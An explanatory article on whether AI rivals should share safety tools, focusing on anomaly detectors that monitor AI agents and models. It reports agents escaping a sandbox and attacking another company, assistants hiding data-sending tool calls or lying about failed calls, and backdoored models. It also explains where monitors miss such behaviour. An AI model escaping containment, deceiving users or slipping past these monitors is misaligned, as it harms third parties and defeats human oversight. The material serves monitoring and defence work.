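# AI safety mechanisms that rivals could share, with anomaly detection as the leading example

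## What it means to share a safety mechanism with a rival

An AI safety mechanism is a technique, tool or procedure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. The companies that build the most advanced systems compete for customers and staff, and the states that host them compete for military and economic strength. Still, a bad failure can hurt people who had nothing to do with the system that failed, so each competitor has some reason to want the others' systems to be safe. Whether competitors should help each other with safety is disputed in AI policy, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of help.

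An AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as text, into an output. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. As the model processes an input, it computes other numbers, called activations, which change with every input. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that its outputs become actions.

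A rival is either a competing AI developer or a state in strategic competition with another. Suppose one developer has built a monitor that raises an alarm when one of its agents tries to reach a system outside the agent's task. An agent assigned to repair a web page does not need to connect to another company's servers. If it tries, the monitor uses anomaly detection, flagging the attempt because it differs from the record of normal work.

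The example is based on a real case. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that during a test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents running on OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a way to say what such a monitor does. They define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, and break the risk from it down as

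Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

where the multiplication sign only means that the three interact. Training an agent so that it does not stray reduces the hazard. Hardening the servers it might attack reduces vulnerability. The monitor does neither of these things. It leaves the agent as it was and cuts exposure, because someone can stop the agent sooner.

### Safety gains and capability gains

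Some safety work also improves a system's general performance, a side effect called a capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety measure. Model B improves that score without changing general capability, while model C improves both. B is the clearer gain for safety, because C's extra intelligence may help it avoid failures but may also make its failures worse.

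Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's ratings of its answers, is the usual example of C. People rate cleverer answers more highly, so a method developers adopted partly for safety also makes the model more capable.

A mechanism is strictly safety-enhancing if it improves safety (ΔS > 0) without changing the general capability of the recipient's system (ΔC = 0). Real techniques only come close to this standard. Researchers estimate ΔC from a limited set of tests, and unchanged scores don't rule out a gain elsewhere. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure both safety and capability, and to look for methods "approximately orthogonal" to capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that every new safety evaluation report how closely its scores track general capability.

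Better tests would not settle the matter, because people disagree about what belongs in ΔC. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal about exchanges between government AI safety institutes, points out that research that makes systems safer also makes them more reliable, which blurs the line between the two kinds of research. The monitor, for example, does not improve any of the agent's answers, so a benchmark would show no change, but a company that trusts its monitor can give agents work that it would otherwise have kept from them. An engineer might call that pure safety, while a competitor's sales department or a defence ministry would probably call it an advantage.

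*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, takes the opposite view, that safety and performance research are separate streams, so rivals can cooperate on security while holding back whatever improves performance. The proceedings cite commercial laboratories' willingness to publish their evaluations and their provenance tools, which trace where content came from. That is fair evidence about tools that sit outside the model, including the monitor, but much weaker evidence about methods that change the model itself, such as training on human feedback.

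### What changes hands

"Sharing the monitor" could mean at least seven things, and they differ greatly in how much they help the recipient and how much they reveal about the giver.

| What the rival gets | In the case of the monitor | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Compare each connection that an agent opens with what its task requires | Very little |
| A written specification | Which actions to log, how to score them, at what score to stop the agent | How the developer expects its agents to fail |
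| Software | The code that collects the logs, computes the scores and halts the agent | Parts of the developer's internal systems, and any bugs in the code |
| A trained detector | The finished classifier, with its own weights | What it catches and, after enough trials, what it misses |
| The data behind it | Logs of normal work and of agents that strayed | Customers' business, and what the agents can do |
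| Incident reports | An account of one escape and of how staff noticed it | A weakness in the developer's defences |
| Joint operation | Staff of both sides watching alarms from both sides' agents | Whatever the shared access exposes, for as long as it lasts |

Sharing only the general idea gives away the least but leaves the recipient with most of the work. Sharing a specification helps more, and there is precedent for sharing no more than that. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites international standards for cryptography, on which countries worked together while each kept its own secure implementation. Sharing a trained detector saves the recipient more effort, but the detector may not work on the recipient's model. If it includes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, that probe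 was trained on a different model from the one the recipient runs.

Incident reports can reveal how capable a developer's models are. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends that developers promptly tell one another about unexpected or important alignment problems, meaning cases in which a model pursues something its makers did not intend. But it also warns against a risk of sharing scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. These scores often track a model's overall capability, so a competitor that sees them may learn that it is falling behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. A report explaining how an agent got past three layers of security would likewise show how capable the agent is.

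*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether an arrangement for limited sharing should cover code, research papers or informal notes, and it pointed to the centres through which companies tell one another about cyberattacks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists more options for today's developers, including joint testing, pooled computing power, models built together for safety tests, common standards, and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Such a pause may well reduce risk, but it doesn't involve sharing a mechanism, and the law treats it quite differently.

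### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two ways of working with a rival. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel. Their example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI without undertaking any joint work. In collaboration, the parties pursue the goals jointly, and the example given is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both, though they concede that scholars have not settled on these meanings.

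Two developers are coordinating if each promises to monitor its agents and builds its own monitor. They need to exchange little more than the promise, though each must then trust the other to keep it or find a way to check. If their engineers write the monitor together, they are collaborating, and each side learns how the other works.

A one-way gift doesn't clearly fit either definition, because the giver and the recipient need not work on anything together. Bucknall and colleagues still count it as cooperation. Their example is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for coded locks on nuclear weapons.

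### Rival companies and rival states

Between companies, the first obstacle is trade secrecy. A developer's logs, code and training methods are part of what it sells, and it cannot take them back once a competitor has seen them. The second is competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually condemn outright agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

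Sharing a monitor with a rival carries fairly little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a lawyers' briefing from the autumn of 2026, likens exchanging incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to sharing cyber-threat information, which the American competition agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns. Discussing model capabilities, release dates or spending on training is riskier, and a pact that nobody will release a new agent until everyone has such a monitor begins to look like a restriction of output.

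Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about pacts of the second kind. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver to cover "certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief said his company needed no waiver to work with the other two on safety. The same article describes a Senate bill that would protect a narrower exchange of information, covering loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and exfiltration attempts by Chinese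 companies. Most of the competition-law experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help.

Guidance would matter because the fear of a lawsuit can stop a lawful exchange. Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Withdraw Guidelines For Collaborations Among Competitors* reports that in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines, including the "safety zones" that companies had relied on. Private parties can also sue, regardless of the agencies' views. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes a new suit alleging that leading developers coordinated to slow the technology down.

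No competition law governs dealings between states. They use export controls and foreign investment screening instead, and the standard is national security. Bucknall and colleagues describe the American versions, which are the Commerce Control List of goods and software subject to export controls (encryption software, for instance) and a committee that reviews foreign investments for dangers to national security. They find that few such tools address the specifics of a given technology. An official deciding whether the monitor may go to a Chinese laboratory would find rules about the recipient but little about whether a monitor is dangerous.

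The current dispute between Washington and Beijing is mainly over chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, and that House leaders of both parties supported putting chip restrictions into the defence bill. A government this concerned about the AI its rival can run will also ask whether a safety monitor helps the rival run more of it.

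Bucknall and colleagues list four things that a state might fear from cooperating on safety. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the giver, or expose other secrets, such as the layout of the networks that a monitor protects. It might also let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written code so that the monitor stays silent when a certain agent breaks out. A company betrayed in this way can go to court, but states have much weaker remedies. This helps to explain why, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, states avoid security agreements that require much transparency and are even less willing to limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same.

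A single transaction often involves both kinds of rivalry. An American developer that gives its monitor to a Chinese one is dealing with both a commercial competitor and a company from a rival state, and it must satisfy the rules that apply to each.

### Three positions

People who have thought about the problem tend towards one of three answers.

- **Share the techniques:** developers and states should give their rivals working safety tools wherever these lower the common risk and reveal little, because the harm from an accident does not stay with whoever caused it.
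- **Share only rules, verification methods and incident reports:** rivals should agree on standards, on technical ways to check each other's claims and on what to tell each other about failures, and each should build its own tools.
- **Withhold:** a developer or state that is ahead should keep its safety techniques to itself, because whatever makes a rival's systems dependable also makes them more useful to the rival.

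Bucknall and colleagues give some support to both sharing and withholding. They accept that states could share a technique that reliably keeps a system from copying and improving itself without human approval, if sharing it reduced global risk and disclosed nothing sensitive. They judge verification methods and shared protocols to be the most suitable areas for cooperation. They also raise four fears that make up much of the case for withholding.

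Much of the disagreement is about facts. How much capability does a given technique add, and does greater reliability count as capability? Can a developer share a mechanism without revealing its own secrets? Would the monitor catch enough real escapes to be worth having, and would it work on agents that its makers have never seen? People also disagree about how the recipient would behave, since a rival with a good monitor might run more dangerous agents (economists call this risk compensation).

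## How anomaly detection flags hazardous behaviour

Whether a monitor catches an agent's hazardous behaviour depends on what the monitor's makers recorded, what they chose to measure and what threshold they set for an alarm. Anomaly detectors measure quite different things, but nearly all follow the same procedure.

### From records to alerts

The developer first records a baseline of operation that it believes to be normal. For an agent, this record comes from logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and lists what such logs can hold: each call to a model or a tool with its inputs and results, messages between agents, times and costs, the agent's permissions, and any reasoning that the agent writes down. The baseline has to be free of hazardous behaviour. If the agent was already sending data to the wrong place during recording, the detector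 will treat that as normal.

The developer then chooses what to measure in each session and records the measurements as a list of numbers called features. The list might hold only two counts, the connections the agent opened and the files it edited, or thousands of activations. The detector can only flag changes that show up in these features, so one that only counts connections can't detect a change in what the agent sends through them.

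Next comes a score, a single number that rises as a session departs from the baseline, and a threshold above which the detector raises an alert. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, monitor conversations with large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and most agents. They start from a fixed allowance for false alarms and choose the threshold t so that

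P(score(x) > t) = α

where x is a safe conversation of a familiar kind and α is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags. They set α at 1%, so of their 2,160 safe test conversations about 22 score above t. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous conversations and interrupt more harmless ones. Nobody needs an example of a dangerous conversation to set t in this way, which is much of the method's appeal. But the 1% holds only for harmless conversations like those in the baseline, and the rate for unfamiliar ones can be far higher.

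The last step is to decide what to do after an alert. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, lists blocking or altering a response, ending the session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, going to the police. Developers usually match the action to the severity of the threat. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the model gives no answer when the score passes the threshold. Halting an agent is more complicated, since it may already have changed half of a website's files when the alert comes.

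If a reviewer finds that a flagged case was harmless, the developer can add it to the baseline. Feng and colleagues added 20 conversations of a kind their detector had been flagging, and most of the false alarms on that kind disappeared. But if a reviewer mistakes a dangerous case for a harmless one, adding it to the baseline makes the detector less likely to flag similar cases.

### Unusual and hazardous are different properties

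The procedure above measures how unusual something is. It doesn't measure harm, and the two can come apart in either direction. For the agent that repairs web pages, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The agent edits the page's files, as it does every day | The agent copies customer records into a public folder, as it did throughout the weeks when the developer recorded the baseline |
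| **Unusual** | The agent connects to a new server because the company changed its hosting provider last night | The agent connects to another company's server and starts guessing passwords |

An anomaly detector can distinguish unusual behaviour from normal behaviour, but its owner wants to distinguish hazardous behaviour from harmless behaviour.

Feng and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch between anomaly and harm. They machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from their baseline, and one of their detectors flagged nearly all of them. In another test set, an assistant hides tool calls from the user, such as calls that send sensitive data to a third party. The detectors missed most of these conversations because they did not differ enough from the baseline on the measures used.

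The case for anomaly detection therefore rests on a correlation between unusualness and danger. Developers can't list every hazard in advance, and Feng and colleagues point out that many known failures of language models happened in situations quite unlike the training data. Where that holds, flagging what is unusual is a rough but useful way to find hazards. Even a well-built detector will miss an agent whose harmful behaviour looks like its ordinary work.

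### Output confidence

The simplest score comes from the model's own output. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, computes a number z for each category and turns these numbers into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, use the largest of these probabilities to measure how normal the input is. If no category gets a high probability, the input may come from a different source than the training data. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming the field, and found their baseline still hard to beat five years later.

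Taken at face value, the probability is a poor measure of confidence, because the exponential function grows so fast that small changes in z produce large changes in p. With three categories and z values of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 67%. Raising the first value to 4 makes it 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. The method still works because it compares probabilities between inputs. Real digits that the network classifies correctly tend to get even higher probabilities than noise, so a threshold can mostly separate the two.

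Language models allow a similar measurement. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Feng and colleagues train a language model on safe conversations only, run it over new ones, and record how low a probability it gives to the tokens that actually appear. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(token_i | earlier tokens) )

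where N is the number of tokens. A conversation that resembles the training data has low perplexity and a strange one has high perplexity.

Averaging over the whole conversation can hide a short anomaly. Suppose that −log p is 2 for an ordinary token and 8 for a strange one. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens that includes ten strange ones, the average rises from 2 to 2.06 and the perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8, which a detector could easily miss. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity helped detect extreme flattery, which affects a whole answer, but did little to detect an assistant's false claim that a function call had succeeded, because the lie takes up only a few tokens.

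### Distance in activation space

A model's output discards most of what the model computed on the way to it. Distance methods use the activations instead. The developer runs the model on normal inputs, notes where their activations lie, and scores a new input by how far away it falls. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m) ]

Here x is the list of features for the new case, and m is the average of those features over the baseline. S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. The superscript T turns the first list into a row so that the multiplication works, and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. The formula measures distance in units of normal variation.

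The formula applies to any features, so a small example can use counts from the agent's logs. Let the first feature be the number of connections the agent opens, relative to its average, and the second the number of files it edits, again relative to average. The mean is then (0, 0). Suppose the variances are 4 and 1 and the two features are uncorrelated. Dividing each squared deviation by its variance gives

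D = √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/1)

| Session | Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | D | Alert at a threshold of 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four more connections than average | (4, 0) | 4 | √(16/4) = 2 | No |
| Three more files than average | (0, 3) | 3 | √(9/1) = 3 | Yes |

The second session gets the alert, although it lies nearer the mean, because the number of connections normally varies more than the number of files. Connections have a standard deviation of 2, so four extra connections are only two standard deviations above the mean, while three extra files are three standard deviations above it. Again, the more unusual session is not necessarily the more hazardous one. The extra files may only mean a bigger repair, and one of the four extra connections could be hazardous.

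Correlation between the features also affects the score. Suppose that big repairs need both more connections and more edits, so that the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance is then 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6, and S has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 1.6 in the other two places. A session at (2, 1), slightly busy in both respects, scores 1.05. A session at (2, −1), with more connections than usual but fewer edits, scores 3.16 and sets off the alarm. Each count is only one standard deviation from its average in both sessions, but an agent rarely connects to more machines than usual while doing less of its job.

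Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this measure to the activations of image classifiers. They compute a separate mean for each category and one covariance matrix for all of them, then score a new image by its squared distance to the nearest mean. In their comparison, this score separated normal from abnormal images better than either ordinary distance or the softmax baseline. They explain that a classifier can assign high confidence to its answer for an abnormal image if the image lies far from the boundary between categories, even though the image is also far from the nearest mean.

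The separate means matter when there are several kinds of normal work. Suppose the agent opens no connections in half of its sessions and ten in the other half, so the average is five. A detector with one mean would then rate a session with five connections as perfectly normal, even though no such session had ever occurred.

Recent work applies the same idea to language models. *Trust The Typical* (2026) models only safe text and treats departures from it as suspect. It represents each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the text's content. In a comparison of the two kinds of distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance separated the safe texts from the toxic ones far better. Feng and colleagues fit their detector to the activations in a language model's last hidden layer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses the change in activations from each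 layer to the next, across all layers, on the reasoning that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in directions where normal processing hardly varies.

With so many features, S becomes hard to estimate. A model with 4,096 activations per layer has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a baseline of a few thousand cases is too small to estimate them reliably. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* ignores the correlations within each layer, which leaves only the 4,096 variances to estimate. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), on detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), keeps the correlations and uses shrinkage. This standard technique pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one so that its inverse stays stable. Ignoring correlations takes less computation, but it would no longer flag the session at (2, −1).

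### Reconstruction error

A network that has learned to reproduce normal data will often do badly on anything else. The developer trains it on the baseline, gives it a new input x, and scores the difference between x and the reproduction x̂:

r(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed an early version alongside their softmax baseline. They attached a decoder to a classifier and trained it to rebuild the input from the classifier's internal features. They then trained another small network, the abnormality module, to use the result to classify the input as normal or abnormal. They trained this module on both clean inputs and inputs they had deliberately distorted, so this version did learn from some artificial anomalies.

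One test of the abnormality module used speech recordings with types of background noise absent from training, such as airport or restaurant noise. The noise raised the classifier's error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%, so the classifier's confidence gave little warning of the change. The abnormality module still detected most of the noisy recordings. Reconstruction can thus reveal that conditions have changed before the model's performance suffers much.

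*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reconstructs activations rather than inputs. Suppose a developer suspects that a model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt includes some trigger, and doesn't know what the trigger is. The developer takes another model, the anchor, and trains it to produce the same activations as the suspect on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing and never learns the hidden part. The gap between the two models on a new prompt x, added up over the layers l, is

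r(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

where h_l stands for the activations at layer l. The gap should be close to zero on ordinary prompts and large when the hidden behaviour starts up. Everything depends on the training prompts being free of the trigger. If it slips in often enough, the copy learns the backdoor too and the gap closes.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can produce an ordinary-looking output in an unusual way. In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for such cases. His example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The model may predict the same image of an undisturbed diamond either because the diamond will stay put or because a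 thief will tamper with the cameras.

ARC's plan is to explain, in terms of the model's internal workings, why the model predicts an undisturbed diamond across a large set of trusted cases, and then to test whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction in each new case. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model may process an outlier normally or an innocent-looking input abnormally. ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training and later turns against its developers, since its good and bad behaviour would have different internal causes.

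In a simplified version, the diamond can appear safe for several separate reasons, each with a known probability. The developer picks a small number ε that is larger than the share of cases in which anyone could have tampered with the cameras. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases counts as "plausibly good". The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set does not explain it.

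Suppose that among trusted cases where the diamond appears safe, nobody tried to steal it in 95%, a lock stopped the thief in 4.5%, and the thief tampered with the cameras in 0.5%. Let ε be 1%. A set that leaves out the tampering cases still covers 99.5% of cases, enough to be plausibly good, so the detector flags a new case of tampering. A set that leaves out the lock cases covers only 95.5%, which is not enough. Every plausibly good set must therefore include the lock cases, so the detector does not flag a new case where the lock stopped the thief.

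If locks instead account for only 0.4% of cases, with quiet days making up the difference, a set without the lock covers 99.6%, and the detector flags the lock's success along with the tampering. ARC acknowledges that a clever new defence against thieves could look as suspicious as a fraud. It suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both respond to the same fact, that the diamond is there, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. In 2022, ARC had neither a finished method for this nor a formal definition of "explanation" that it considered adequate.

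Experiments have so far used cruder substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, which included Bob. They trained their detectors only on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out faulty reasoning among hard questions with new names. They varied the names because, in an earlier version with only two, a detector could score well by identifying Alice's prompts without detecting any difference in how the model reasoned.

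Johnston and colleagues tried three kinds of features. The first was plain activations. The second came from attribution, which estimates how much the final answer would change if a given part of the computation were altered. The third came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored cases by Mahalanobis distance, by comparison with the nearest trusted cases, and by the number of active features that had never appeared in the trusted set. The detectors worked well on some tasks and performed close to chance on others. Most of them measure distance in activation space with richer features, and none contains an explanation in ARC's sense, so the experiment is a weak test of the original proposal.

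The same experiment covers two ways of using a detector. In the offline setting, the detector can also learn from an unlabelled batch of the cases it has to judge, which suits a developer content to improve gradually as odd cases come in. In the online setting, it has only the trusted cases to learn from and must catch the first bad case as it happens. A monitor meant to stop an escaping agent is in the online setting, which was somewhat harder for the detectors.

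### An agent's sequence of actions

An agent's owner can compare its tool calls with those from earlier runs without looking inside the model. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that directs patients at a clinic. The agent looks up the symptoms, analyses the patient's description, and then calls the tool for each department the patient should visit. From past logs, TraceAegis works out which tools have to come first and which can run in any order. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may see orthopaedics or psychiatry first, so TraceAegis puts the two departments on the same level. It then splits long sequences into short, recurring units and summarises the conditions under which each unit makes sense.

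A new sequence P is normal only if it passes two checks:

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

The structural check compares the order of the calls with past patterns. An agent would fail this check if it called the orthopaedics tool before looking up any symptoms. The semantic check tests whether the steps make sense together. If a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department, the sequence fails even though the order of calls is familiar. The semantic check gives the method a chance of catching harm that looks like routine work. For example, an agent that emails a report every evening might one day attach the customer database while making the usual calls in the usual order.

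TraceAegis needs only the inputs and outputs of the tools and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. Liu and colleagues limited it to this data because companies often can't see the prompts or internal reasoning of the agents they deploy. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of interception from recording built into the agent's own software, which can directly access information such as the agent's internal state and any reasoning it exposes. They also treat messages between agents as a separate category to log. In an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, those messages might reveal more than any one agent's actions.

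Many anomalies in an agent's record are plain malfunctions. *TrajAD* (2026) lists invented parameters, endless loops and redundant steps, most of which waste money but endanger nobody. Its detector learns from correct sequences and from faulty versions that the researchers made by altering them, which makes it similar to a classifier trained to recognise known faults.

### Detectors of known harms

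The detectors that the Frontier Model Forum describes as industry practice mostly look for particular harms. A hazard classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, or follows a written instruction to judge whether a text is harmful. A probe also learns from labelled examples, but its input is the model's internal activations. A linear probe, the common form, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it takes very little compute to run. The Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model. It lists systems that flag unusual internal states among promising research directions.

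A probe is trained on labelled examples, of deception for instance, and measures how closely new activations resemble them. A Mahalanobis detector may use the same activations, but it is fitted only to normal operation and measures distance from it. A deception probe should therefore not flag a harmless conversation in Swahili, but it may also miss a kind of deception that its makers never thought of.

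Feng and colleagues give an example of the second failure. In the training data for their hazard classifier, function calls always succeed and the label is always "safe". Then, in use, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The classifier has learned that function calls are safe and lets the lie through, whereas an anomaly detector can react to the unfamiliar error. In practice their anomaly detectors also caught few cases of this sort. The argument for using both still holds, because the two kinds of detector tend to fail for different reasons. Feng and colleagues combine them in one score:

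combined(x) = hazard(x) + λ · anomaly(x)

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce the share of known harms that the system catches. This lets unfamiliarity add to an alarm without weakening the defence against those harms.

Other designs mix anomaly detection with classification. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures how far a model's activations lie from a region of harmless cases and from a region of labelled malicious ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) keeps one centre for safe inputs and another for unsafe ones, and flags an input as new only if it lies far from both. A standard request for bomb-making instructions would sit close to the unsafe centre, so it would count as familiar even though it is hazardous. A classifier trained on such requests handles it without anomaly detection.

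### What each method needs to read

There are different levels of access to a model. An outsider may see only text and logs. Someone who runs the model on software that exposes its activations can read those too. Someone with the weights can also rerun the whole computation, alter parts of it and train modified copies.

| Method | What it scores | What it needs from the monitored system |
|---|---|---|
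| Output confidence | How low the top probability is | Output probabilities |
| Perplexity | How improbable the text is | Text, if a separate model does the scoring |
| Distance | How far the features lie from the baseline | Activations, or only text if a separate model reads it |
| Reconstruction error | How badly a trained network reproduces the case | The input, or activations together with the weights of a second model to train as the copy |
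| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Whether the usual internal causes produced the output | Activations, and weights for methods that alter the computation |
| Action sequences | How far the tool calls depart from past patterns | Logs |
| Probes | Resemblance to known harms inside the model | Activations |
| Hazard classifiers | Resemblance to known harms in the text | Text |

The entries for perplexity and distance depend on whose model processes the input. Lee and colleagues use activations from the classifier they are monitoring. Feng and colleagues use activations from a separate model that they trained to read conversations, so their detector could monitor another developer's chatbot without access to its internals. But those activations reflect how the separate model processed the conversation, so they might show nothing unusual if the chatbot gave a normal answer for an abnormal reason,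 as in ARC's vault example.

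## The case for giving rivals safety techniques

Sharing a safety technique with a rival can protect the sharer when the rival's accidents could harm it. For example, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a separate company. If Hugging Face had owned a better monitor than OpenAI's, it could have protected itself by giving OpenAI that monitor. The same reasoning applies to competitors and hostile states, even if the sharer doesn't want them to succeed.

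The harms that matter most between states are those that cross borders. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Knight and Singer (2026) point out that someone in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack power grids and hospital networks. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* adds that the United States and China both face the dangers of unintended escalation and the loss of human control over critical decisions.

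Sharing a safety technique also takes less trust than most things rivals negotiate over. A rival may gain by secretly breaking a promise to slow its development, but it usually gains by using a working monitor it has been given, because its own staff, customers and citizens are likely to suffer when its agents go wrong. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, considers trust between the two governments both unrealistic and unnecessary. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange information about new threats and how to handle them. He adds that future breakthroughs in safety may just as well come from China, and that both countries would benefit from sharing them.

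The case for sharing applies only to harm that the recipient also wants to avoid. A government that orders its agents to attack a power grid, for example, will switch the monitor off.

### A break-even rule

Let p be the chance, over some period, of a serious accident in the rival's system, and p′ the chance once the rival has the technique. L is the loss that such an accident would cause the sharer, and c is the competitive cost of sharing, such as lost sales or a smaller military lead. If the sharer keeps the technique, its expected loss is p × L. If it shares, it expects to lose p′ × L and also pays c. Sharing therefore pays when

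(p − p′) × L > c

Suppose that the monitor would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and that L is 500, in millions of dollars, say. The gain is 0.01 × 500 = 5, so sharing pays only if c is below 5. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | p | p′ | L | Sharing pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| The rival installs the monitor on only half of its agents | 2% | 1.5% | 500 | 2.5 |
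| Most of the harm stays inside the rival's own country | 2% | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| The accident is a hundred times rarer and a thousand times more costly | 0.02% | 0.01% | 500,000 | 50 |

Because L counts only the sharer's own loss, the rule tests only whether sharing benefits the sharer. Suppose the accident would cause the world a loss of 5,000, of which the sharer would bear a tenth. Sharing would save the world an expected 50, but the sharer would gain only 5 of that. If c were 10, a selfish developer would keep the monitor to itself, even though the world as a whole would be better off if it shared. A government could correct this by paying the developer to share.

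For a company, L can include indirect losses. After a bad accident, customers and regulators may not distinguish carefully between developers, so a competitor's failure can hurt a company whose own systems were not involved.

The result also depends on what the rival would have done without help. If it would have built an equally good monitor six months later, sharing one lowers the risk only for those six months. The sharer also gives up less of a competitive advantage, because its lead would have lasted only six months.

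### Putting numbers on the rule

A company can make a reasonable guess at c because it knows what the monitor cost to build and can ask customers how much the monitor influenced their choice. For a state, c is a change in the balance of power, which is much harder to express as a number.

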